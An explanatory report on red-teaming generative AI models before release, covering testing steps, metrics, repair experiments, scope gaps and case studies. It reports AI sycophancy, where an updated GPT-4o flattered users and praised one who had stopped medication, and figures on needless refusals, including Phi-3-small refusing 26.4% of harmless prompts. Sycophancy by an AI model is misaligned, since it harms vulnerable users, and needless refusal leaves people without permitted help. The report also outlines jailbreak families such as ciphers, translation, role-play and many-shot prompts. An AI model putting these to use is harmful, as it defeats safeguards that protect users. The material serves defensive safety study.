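# How Much Red-Teaming a Generative Model Needs Before Release, and What Happens When It Gets Too Little

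## What red-teaming is and where it comes in the release of a model

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find the harmful outputs it can produce before its users do. It applies mainly to generative models, which produce text, images, audio, video or actions in response to a request (a "prompt"). A red team can consist of people, programs, or both. It sends the model prompts meant to draw out harmful outputs, examines the responses, and adjusts its approach. The harms it looks for range from instructions for crimes to bad medical advice, and the user it imitates need not be malicious. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team plays both attackers and ordinary people who run into a failure by accident.

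The name "red-teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and American planners later used red for the Soviet Union (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, and AI developers took it up widely after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

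The term "red-teaming" comes from security work, where a red team examines an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. AI developers mostly use it more narrowly, for deliberate attempts to make a system produce harmful or unwanted output so that someone can repair the cause. The term still causes some disagreement. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, quotes a practitioner whose security colleagues say that testing a model for fairness is "not really red-teaming".

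### The four steps

Ofcom, the British regulator of communications and online safety, interviewed experts and firms about red-teaming and took part in some exercises itself. Its report, *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), divides the process into four steps.

The organisers begin by assembling a team and setting objectives. They can leave the exercise open to find harms that nobody expected, or aim it at one harm, defined beforehand with examples of what does and does not count. The choice depends on what the model can produce, who will use it and how they will access it. The team then writes scenarios in which someone asks an innocent question, sets out to misuse the model or tries to get round a filter.

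The testers then attack the model. Ofcom gives the example of a fictional social media service, popular with children, that tests a planned chatbot for content about eating disorders. Its testers write prompts by hand and then have a language model produce variations, until they have 10,000. Many attacks in such an exercise are attempts at a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many current models resist most of the well-known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones.

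In the third step, people or programs judge the outputs. Some teams mark each one as safe or unsafe. ActiveFence, a company that tests models, has used a five-point scale that separates a real refusal from an answer that was harmless only because the model failed to recognise the request. The distinction is useful because a more capable successor might recognise the request and comply. In the fictional exercise, the chatbot turns out to produce distressing images more readily than distressing text, and one family of attacks works especially well.

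The last step is to act on the findings. The fictional service adds filters against that family of attacks and against distressing images, and it does not release the chatbot until they are in place.

### Benchmarks, safety training, filters and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, and evaluators score every model's responses in the same way so that they can rank the models. Red-teaming results mostly can't be used for ranking, because each team designs its attacks for a particular system. But a benchmark only covers harms that its makers had already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a model gains a new ability, it may bring harms that no benchmark covers yet, and a red team can look for them.

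Developers often use both. For GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, the company ran a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. It then set automated attackers on the model that read its answers and adjusted their strategy over several turns, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and tests.)

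Safety training, filters and monitoring are safeguards. They change what a model does or what reaches the user, while benchmarks and red-teaming only measure it. Safety training teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. A filter is a separate program that inspects requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks some of them. Monitoring after release means watching live use for signs of misuse or failure, so that the company can close an account or tighten a filter.

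Developers layer these safeguards because each one sometimes fails, and another may catch what it misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks and safeguards, calls this approach "defence-in-depth". Red-teaming shows where the layers fail. It also gives developers the specific examples of failures that they need for safety training.

### One chatbot from training to release

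Suppose a developer trains a language model, and a pharmacy chain wants to use it to build a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The model learns from a large body of text that includes facts about both safe and dangerous doses. During safety training, the developer teaches the model to answer ordinary questions about doses and to direct anyone who seems at risk of self-harm to a crisis line.

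The developer then runs a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The model answers 990 safely, up from 970 for the previous model. It has improved on those questions, but the developer doesn't yet know how it behaves on others.

The red team now starts work on the release candidate, the version the developer is considering for release. The team includes two pharmacists, a specialist in suicide prevention and several security testers. The pharmacists, playing ordinary customers, find that the model sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names. The security testers find a jailbreak that makes the model give dangerous advice nearly every time. Neither problem had appeared in the benchmark.

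The developer retrains the model on examples of both failures, and the pharmacy chain adds a filter that checks every dose against a reference table. The testers then repeat the attacks that used to work, a step engineers call regression testing, and try new ones, because a repair can miss a close variant or break something else. Somebody decides whether to release the chatbot only after this retesting. After release, the chain monitors the chatbot by reading a random sample of its answers and following up complaints, and the next red team starts from what the chain learns.

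Real releases follow this sequence only roughly. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists new safety training, internal and external jailbreak testing with fixes, regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, new automated attacks, and monitoring after launch. The jailbreak tests in the system card targeted the model without the filters that protect it in use, so the finished product should be harder to attack. Ofcom advises firms to repeat red-teaming after every major change to a model, including once before and once after they add safeguards.

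### Attack success rate and harm rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a scorer counts as having produced a harmful output. If the pharmacy chatbot's red team made 2,000 attempts before the repairs and 60 of them produced a harmful answer, the rate would be 3%.

The harm rate is the probability that one request, drawn from a stated kind of use, produces a harmful output. Ordinary customers do not behave like a red team, so the 3% figure does not mean that 3% of customers would have received dangerous advice. Perhaps one in 10,000 of their requests would have produced a harmful output, a harm rate of 0.01%. At 50,000 requests a day, that would still be five harmful answers a day.

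Suppose also that 45 of the 60 successes came from the one jailbreak, which the team had tried 50 times. For a person who uses that jailbreak, the harm rate is around 90%. If the team had used it in 1,000 of its 2,000 attempts, the attack success rate would have been about 45% for the same model. Because the rate depends on the choice of attacks and on the scorer, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) disputes many comparisons between such rates. OpenAI similarly cautions that error rates on its hardest safety tests are "not representative of average production traffic".

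### How testing can make a release safer

Testing alone changes nothing in a model. If the developer in the example had filed away the red team's report and released the model unchanged, customers would have used the same chatbot as if nobody had tested it. Ofcom says that red-teaming is "not in and of itself a mitigation". At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. Red-teaming makes a model safer only if people act on the findings, which they can do in three ways.

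The most direct result of red-teaming is repair, through further training, a new filter or some other safeguard. It is often hard for outsiders to tell how much red-teaming contributed to a given repair. On its own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques, so the figures do not show how much the red team's discoveries contributed.

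Findings can also lead a developer to delay, restrict or cancel a release. OpenAI limited access to Voice Engine, a model that produces synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. In August 2026 TechSpot reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because of its "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. That decision was based on the model's capabilities rather than on a particular jailbreak. A delay only postpones the harm unless the developer uses the time to reduce the risk.

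The third way is to warn deployers. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models did. It also reported that the model improved with safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a product gives the model before the user's messages. A company that builds on the model without a system prompt therefore has reason to write such instructions. These results came from Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, but a red team's findings can be just as useful to deployers. If the pharmacy chain hears about the two confused drugs, it can add its dose filter even when the developer has no time to retrain the model. A warning is probably the weakest of the three, since it protects customers only if the deployer reads it and has the means to respond.

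### Three ways in which testing can be thin

A developer can truthfully say that it red-teamed a model and still have done too little. For example, it may have used too few people, hours or attempts, or given the team too little access to the system. Ofcom estimated that its fictional exercise, a first attempt covering a single type of harm, would take 143 person-days. A team that spends an afternoon on the same task may well see no harmful output, but that would be weak evidence that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that red teams with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws.

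A team can also test long and hard but cover only part of what could go wrong. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice tends to cover "narrow slices of AI risk", namely those that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. When Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both text and images, it found the image input much more vulnerable than the text input. More testing of the text input would not have revealed this. In the pharmacy example, security testers working without the pharmacists might never have noticed the confusion between the two drugs.

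Firms do not always act on what red-teaming finds. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards after an exercise, and that some may skip this step because they are eager to deploy. Majumdar and colleagues write that without a process for turning findings into fixes, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". One expert observed that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that appears only after 20 or more exchanges, because ordinary users rarely go that far. This is a reasonable way to set priorities when the concern is accidental harm, but less so when a determined attacker could do serious damage.

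Extra hours of red-teaming help with the first problem, but they do little for the second unless someone also widens the list of targets, and they don't help with the third.

### Untested models and unpublished tests

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer skipped red-teaming or kept the results private. Developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a system card, but they vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and Ofcom found that they often choose not to disclose what their red teams discovered. When no results are public, the accurate description is therefore "no known red-teaming", unless the developer, a former employee or an investigator has established that no tests took place.

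Secrecy still has a drawback. A developer that tests in private can fix its model or delay the release, but it cannot warn the pharmacy chain, which must repeat the tests or trust that somebody ran them.

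## Repairing what the testers find, and how much safer that makes a model

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all reported large improvements after training models on attacks like those a red team finds. As with GPT-6 Astra, it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the red team's work and how much an ordinary user would notice.

### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of small language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the company's safety work on the models and calls the method a "break-fix" cycle.

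To begin the cycle, the training team took public sets of harmful requests and suitable answers, rewrote some of the answers with GPT-4, and added its own examples aimed at problems the red team had reported. It then trained the model on this material, mixed with ordinary examples of good answers. Before the red team saw the result, the training team ran benchmarks on several versions and chose the release candidates.

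The red team, which worked independently of the training team, played two kinds of user when attacking these candidates. One simply asked for harmful content, sometimes over several messages. The other wrote the request in a simple code, pasted in a publicly known jailbreak, or began with innocent questions and escalated. Software sent many of the prompts and scored the responses, and members of the red team checked the scores by hand. Microsoft listed the weaknesses found by the benchmarks and the attacks, and used the list to decide what data to collect for the next round. It repeated this cycle several times and found that doing so dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically does.

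Microsoft ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds of testing and repair. The share of harmful responses fell by 75% on average.

The 75% fall may well overstate the gain. The prompts came from the same red team whose reports had shaped the training data, so the models had in effect been trained for the test. The fall could be much smaller on attacks that nobody at Microsoft had thought of.

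Reusing a red team's prompts can also mislead for a purely statistical reason. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer. About 100 will work on the first try. If the testers keep those 100 and run them again on the same, unrepaired model, only about 10 will work, which looks like a 90% improvement. This would affect the Phi-3 figure only to the extent that Microsoft chose prompts because they had worked before.

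The 75% fall reflects the public data as well as the red team's work, because Microsoft compared the finished models with versions that had no safety training.

The training also led to needless refusals. A public benchmark includes 250 harmless prompts written to catch them, and the mid-sized Phi-3-small refused 26.4% of these, along with 96.5% of the benchmark's harmful prompts. A version of Meta's Llama 3 of similar size refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts but only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so needless refusals can evidently be much rarer.

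Several rounds of repair still left some weaknesses in Microsoft's Phi models. When the company's red team tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages, the model resisted common jailbreaks. But role-playing over several messages still got it to produce violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

### Meta's figures for Llama 2

Meta's figures for Llama 2 (2023) avoid part of this problem because they come from new attacks. More than 350 people red-teamed the model over several months, and Meta counted how many successful prompts each tester wrote per hour. On the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the average time a tester needed to find a failure rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

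Meta also checked whether old findings stayed fixed. On average, each new candidate resisted about 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, so roughly one known attack in ten still worked after the retraining meant to stop it.

These numbers still don't isolate the effect of red-teaming, because Meta was improving the rest of its safety training over the same months. The testers may have changed too. If they ran out of ideas, the model would look safer than it was, and if they became more skilled, the true improvement would be larger than the figures suggest.

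### A controlled experiment with story-writing models

To find out what the attacks themselves contribute, researchers need to compare models that differ only in whether they trained on those attacks. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) came closest to this comparison. The team, at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, chose a simple task so that people without special training could recognise a failure.

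In their system, one model added a sentence to a three-sentence passage of fiction. A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, then estimated the probability that the new sentence described an injury to a character, and blocked the sentence if the estimate was too high. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as injuries. A failure was a sentence that contained an injury and got past the classifier.

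The researchers trained four versions of the classifier. They trained the baseline on 166,210 labelled excerpts, drawn from fan fiction and continued by the story-writing model. For the second version, they added 1,492 labelled attacks, which were passages contractors wrote by hand that contained an injury but fooled the classifier. For the third, they had GPT-3 paraphrase the handwritten attacks, which added 12,514 examples. For the fourth, they added another 4,904 examples, which contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of the chance of injury.

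Each time the researchers added attacks, they removed the same number of ordinary excerpts, so all four classifiers trained on the same amount of data. Otherwise, a better result might have come simply from more examples. Attacks made up about 11% of the last version's training data.

Contractors then attacked all four classifiers with the tool over 14 days. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one it was, to keep the best attackers from ending up on the weakest classifier. Other contractors checked that each successful passage contained an injury. In a smaller trial, contractors also attacked the first and last versions without the tool.

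| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Training on attacks roughly doubled the time it took to find another one. The estimate for testers using the tool is fairly precise. Without the tool, the time rose by a factor of 2.2, but that trial was smaller, so the estimate ranges from 1.5 to 3.5. In ordinary stories, the two intermediate classifiers missed 3 and 2 of the injuries, so performance there hardly changed at any stage.

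Even against the last classifier, though, a contractor with the tool found more than two failures an hour. Most attacks that beat that classifier also worked on the earlier versions, which suggests that the training had left old weaknesses in place rather than created new ones.

The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each passage had fooled, rated the severity of ten passages per classifier. The worst of the ten that fooled the baseline revealed that a character had lost his only hand, while the worst that fooled the last version only implied that someone's father had died. But the contractors had no particular reason to look for severe cases. After the work came out, a member of the team used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury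 at 0.1%, low enough to let the passage through. The team also came to suspect that the classifier had partly learned to recognise its attackers' style, which would make it look more robust than it was.

### Which harms the repairs reduce

Little can be concluded from the unchanged result on ordinary stories, because with only 2 misses the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate. Two misses are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 2,447 injuries. The baseline also had little room to improve, because it had been trained on a great deal of ordinary text and used a very strict cut-off.

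Still, it makes sense that training on attacks mainly protects against people who are trying to get around a model's safeguards, and that it does so by slowing them down. It does much less for users who aren't trying to, at least when the developer already has plenty of data resembling their use. It also doesn't fix rare failures that are missing from the data and that testers didn't find.

This conclusion does not extend to every fault in the pharmacy chatbot. Repairing its jailbreak would protect against people who use that jailbreak or a similar one. But the pharmacists behaved like customers when they found that the chatbot confused two drugs, so repairing that fault would reduce the harm that customers meet. Everyone who attacked the Redwood classifiers was looking for unusual failures, so we can learn little from the experiment about the kind of testing the pharmacists did. A developer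 that wants fewer accidents should probably have some of its red team ask ordinary questions.

### Newer evidence from OpenAI

The Redwood classifiers were tiny by current standards. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, March 2026) applied a related method to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models. The goal was to make the model follow the "instruction hierarchy", a rule about whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's own instructions come first, followed by those of the company that builds the product, then the user's, and finally any text from a tool, such as a web page. Many jailbreaks are attempts to reverse this order.

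The researchers used attacks throughout the training. Each exercise contained a rule, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program that checked whether the model had kept it. A second model, with no safety restrictions, wrote a message to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tried the message on the current version, saw whether it had worked, and revised it until it gave up or ran out of tries. GPT-5-Mini then trained on the final message. Because the attacker always practised against the latest version, its attacks became harder to resist as training went on. The researchers mixed in a few ordinary tasks, such as writing, to preserve the model's other skills.

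They then hired 127 people to attack the original and the retrained model, and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of a model and a type of task. Everyone who succeeded at a combination shared its bounty, so the hardest ones paid best. The attackers succeeded in 36% of their tasks against the original model and in 12% against the retrained one. When a monitor also checked each answer for violations, they succeeded in 7%. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the retrained model, compared with 33 against the original, so the lower success rate was not due to giving up sooner.

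This effect is larger than the one at Redwood, but its cause is less clear. Guo and colleagues did not train a version on the same exercises with simple conflicts in place of the attacks, so some of the improvement may have come just from practice at following the hierarchy. But the model trained against a program and then held up better against people, so it must have learned more than how to resist that one program.

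Some evidence suggests that retraining also helps outside deliberate attacks. OpenAI tested the retrained model on difficult, safety-sensitive conversations chosen to represent real use. With a written safety policy in its system prompt, the model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the original, and was about as helpful. This looks more encouraging than the Redwood result on ordinary stories, but OpenAI's original model had more room to improve, and the missing comparison matters here too.

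Answer quality fell slightly. In comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, the share of chats in which the model gave the better answer fell from 71% to 66%. The researchers had included harmless requests made to look like forbidden ones, so that the model would not be rewarded for refusing everything. When they left these out, the model refused far more requests it should have answered.

The retrained model was still vulnerable to an attacker that kept learning. When Guo and colleagues froze the model and trained a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains both the attacker and the defender. The attacker scores higher the closer it brings the defender to a fully harmful answer, and the defender learns to lower that score by refusing or giving a safe answer.

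### Whether a repair carries over to new attacks

A repair that blocks only the exact prompt in a red team's report is almost worthless, because an attacker can change a few words. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well repairs block attacks other than the ones they were made to block.

The researchers took six known jailbreak strategies and prepared two versions of each. One strategy, for instance, hides a harmful request in a code. The developer might see examples in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and later face the same trick in Morse code. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and they used these to improve a filter on incoming requests.

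They tried five kinds of repair on three models. Retraining the filter on the imitations worked best. From a single example, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the kind the filter had seen and by 93.6% for unseen variants. The variants kept about 6% of their original success and the familiar attacks 0.4%, so a small change to a known attack made it roughly 16 times as likely to survive the repair.

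Filters that look for fixed patterns of text did well against familiar attacks but noticeably worse against variants. With the retrained filter, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12% when the researchers used only the original examples, and about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. A red team's report is therefore more useful to a developer as a starting point for generating similar attacks than as a list of prompts to block.

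All five repairs caused the system to refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations filtered to remove inappropriate content. The retrained filter added the fewest refusals, an increase they call minimal. But they had adjusted its cut-off to keep refusals at their earlier level and had trained it on harmless requests from the same collection, so the increase could be larger for a product whose users write differently.

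All the variants in this experiment came from strategies that had already been used against the defence, so the results do not show that a repair would stop an entirely new one. Rapid repair also comes too late if a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because it cannot begin until somebody notices the first successful attack.

### How many rounds of repair would be enough

If testing and repair go on long enough, will a developer eventually fix everything? Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when the answer is yes. They imagine a fixed list of N possible attacks and a series of rounds, each consisting of some testing followed by repairs. They assume three things:

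- **Continued discovery.** In every round, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being found.
- **Effective repair.** Once the testers find an attack, the developer fixes it before the next round.
- **Retained protection.** An attack that the developer has fixed stays fixed.

The mathematics is short. An attack that works at the start of a round survives it with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. The probability that at least one of the N attacks survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This in turn is no larger than Ne^(−εt). If the developer wants the chance of any survivor to be no more than δ, it is enough to continue for

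t ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If there are 1,000 possible attacks (N), each with a 1% chance of being found per round, and the tolerance for having missed any is 5% (δ), then N/δ is 20,000. Its natural logarithm is about 9.90, and dividing that by 0.01 and rounding up gives 991 rounds. An automated system running one round an hour would need about six weeks, while a team running one a week would need about 19 years.

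The formula is far more sensitive to ε than to N. A thousand times as many attacks, a million in all, would raise the requirement only to 1,682 rounds, but making each attack ten times as hard to find would raise it to 9,904. The number of rounds therefore depends mostly on the attacks that testers are least likely to find, and repeating a familiar set of prompts won't find those. Unreliable repairs have a similar effect. If only half of them worked, and the failed ones did no damage, the developer would need 1,981 rounds.

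Testers need far fewer rounds when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who picks one attack at random in each round. With 1,000 attacks and a separate repair for each, their formula gives an average of about 7,485 rounds to fix them all. If the attacks fall into 50 equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, the average drops to 225. The experiments of Peng and colleagues suggest that real repairs fall between these two cases, because they stop most of a family but not all of it.

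These numbers illustrate the logic and can't serve as a schedule. Nobody knows N or ε for a real model.

### When attacks multiply or repairs come undone

The list of possible attacks grows as developers add capabilities to a model. When developers let a model read longer prompts, attackers can fill the extra space with hundreds of examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, and the model may follow the pattern. That attack did not exist when prompts had to be short. New tools and new kinds of input also make new attacks possible.

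Majumdar and Chavan show that a weaker guarantee holds when the list of attacks keeps growing. Under similar assumptions, the developer will eventually fix any particular attack, but it may never have fixed all of them at once. For example, if the developer repairs one attack in each round while new ones keep arriving, it will get to every attack in time, but an attacker can always find one that it hasn't fixed yet.

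In that situation it matters how much effort the search takes. The same paper includes a model of an attacker who searches only as hard as the expected reward justifies. The probability that the attacker breaks in before the developer finds the flaw is

p = 1 − √(mμc/(vr)),

or zero if this is negative. Here m is the rate at which the developer finds the flaw, μ is the speed of repair after a break-in, c is the attacker's cost per unit of effort, v is the value of a working attack per unit of time, and r is how productive the attacker's effort is. In the paper's main example v is 4 and the other quantities are 1, so the attacker succeeds half the time. Now suppose that finding an attack takes twice as much effort, as it did after the training at Redwood. That halves r, and the probability falls to 29%. The values are invented, but they show how a repair that merely slows attackers down can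 still prevent harm, because some attackers will decide that the search is no longer worth it. An attacker who cares little about cost will keep going.

It is worse for the developer when a later update undoes a repair. According to *DataShield* (2026), further training may weaken a safety-trained model's refusals. If the pharmacy chain trained the developer's model on its own product catalogue, for example, it could reopen a jailbreak that the developer had closed.

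Even a small rate of such losses prevents the process from finishing. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, if each repaired attack has a 0.1% chance of working again after every update, the number of open attacks will settle at about 91, where discoveries and losses balance. More rounds at the same pace will not lower that number. The developer would have to find attacks faster or lose fewer repairs.

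For this reason Majumdar and Chavan propose regression tests for every update, using a growing collection of past attacks and another of harmless requests. A new version of a filter would have to block all the attacks and none of the harmless requests, so it could not pass by blocking everything. When a model's answers vary between tries, one successful retest is not enough, and the developer has to decide how often an old attack may still work. Llama 2 would have failed a strict version of this check, since about a tenth of the known attacks still worked on each new candidate.

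## Choosing what to attack, and the failures that come from leaving something out

Majumdar and Chavan's formula assumes that testers have at least a small chance of finding each attack in each round. If a test plan leaves out a whole language or kind of user, that chance falls to roughly zero there, and more rounds won't help. Somebody therefore has to decide the scope of the test, meaning what the team will attack, before the attacks begin.

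The scope of a red-teaming exercise sets which harms, kinds of user, languages, media and conversation lengths the team will test, and whether it attacks the finished product or only the model inside it. Eight harms, five kinds of user, ten languages, three media and three conversation lengths make 3,600 combinations, so every plan leaves something out.

### Kinds of harm

A model can be well defended against one kind of harmful content and still be open to another that the red-teaming plan left out. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, came with a filter for explicit images, but its developers did not document what the filter blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked this out from the code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

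The filter converted each image into a list of numbers representing its content and compared it with 17 stored lists, each standing for a forbidden concept. If the image's list was too close to any of these, the filter blacked out the image. The developers had published the stored numbers but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues converted many candidate words in the same way and, by looking for matches, identified 15 of the concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did not block violent or gory images. Three extra concepts made the filter stricter with images of children, but only about the same 17 concepts, so it did not block violent images of children either.

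Even the protection against nudity was weak. One prompt that placed a naked figure on a billboard above a street beat the filter about half the time. Testers may need many attempts to find a weakness like that, but a single violent prompt would have shown that the filter didn't cover violence. It isn't clear whether the developers overlooked violence or chose to allow it. Either way, companies that built on the model had no easy way to know they needed their own filter.

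Coverage still differs between companies. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested two commercial models on disturbing pictures and found that GPT-4.1 blocked only sexual ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked severely violent ones.

### Kinds of user

An answer that is safe for one person can harm another. Advice on fasting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder. Testers who imagine only adults will mark this advice as safe, and the developer may first hear of the problem from a parent. People in distress are also easy to miss, because someone who is losing touch with reality may not ask for anything forbidden, and a test that counts refusals will then show nothing wrong.

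Some users also act together. Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, in March 2016, and within a day a coordinated group had got it to post racist messages. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and explained that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this attack. Lee (2016), in *Tay*, reported for the BBC that the company did not describe the weakness, so outsiders can't judge how easily a red team would have found it. But testers who work separately poorly imitate a crowd that shares whatever works, so a plan for a public chatbot could include a group of testers who share their successful attacks.

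### Languages and media

When red-teaming leaves out a language, attackers can use it to get past the model's safeguards, and ordinary speakers of that language are less protected. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) reports that in 2023, researchers used Google Translate to translate harmful English requests into languages with little training data, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Developers have since dealt with many single-message attacks of this kind, but attacks spread over several messages still work.

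Claims that a test covers many languages need checking. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found that safety datasets in the African languages they studied had no examples about self-harm or sexual content that native speakers had written. A developer could list one of these languages as covered without having tested either harm. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only.

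Text and images that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a picture of a skunk and abusive beside a picture of a group of people. A team that tests captions and pictures separately would pass both. Teams sometimes test speech by transcribing it and running their usual text tests, but a transcript loses sarcasm and any sign that the model has imitated a real person's voice.

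### Length of conversation

Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine to a limited group in February 2023. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company had not intended. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. GeekWire reported that New York Times columnist Kevin Roose found one exchange so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

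Microsoft had built a search tool, but people were also using it for entertainment, which the company "didn't fully envision". People looking for a fact rarely ask 15 questions in a row, but those chatting for fun may well do so, and some sessions lasted two hours. Bing's AI-powered answers had received a thumbs-up from 71% of users, but an overall rating reveals little about unusual conversations.

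Microsoft's fix was to cap chats at five questions and answers per session and 50 per day. It noted that only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages, but 1% of a million conversations is 10,000, and the people who talk to a chatbot for hours may include some of the most vulnerable.

### The finished product and the bare model

Testers often reach a model through an API, which lets a program send it requests directly. Most people instead use an app or web page, where the company may add a system prompt, filters, web search and a memory of earlier chats. A team that tests only through the API may misjudge what those people will see.

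In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked the same OpenAI model 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks, through both ChatGPT and the API. Accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points. But the model often answered questions in one setting that it refused in another, and turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to eight points.

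A finished product has more safeguards than the bare model, but it isn't always safer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT with the API, using a language model to play the users. GPT-4o was safer in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat more harmfully in ChatGPT, though the difference was much smaller. A team therefore can't test the bare model and apply a standard correction. It makes sense to attack both the model and the product, because a filter can hide a weakness in the model that will matter if someone finds a way round the filter.

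### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not be sycophantic, meaning they should not flatter users or agree with them just to please them. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether an update could be released measured sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed.

OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

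The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so a routine update might not have received any. Staff also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Finally, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it.

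OpenAI gave the user trial more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was badly suited to catching the sycophancy because it measured users' approval, and training on users' approval had probably helped cause the problem.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT was soon validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT praising a user for speaking their truth after they reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behavior to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy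 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release on testers' judgement alone, even if user trials looked good. It planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged for outside verification of the fixes.

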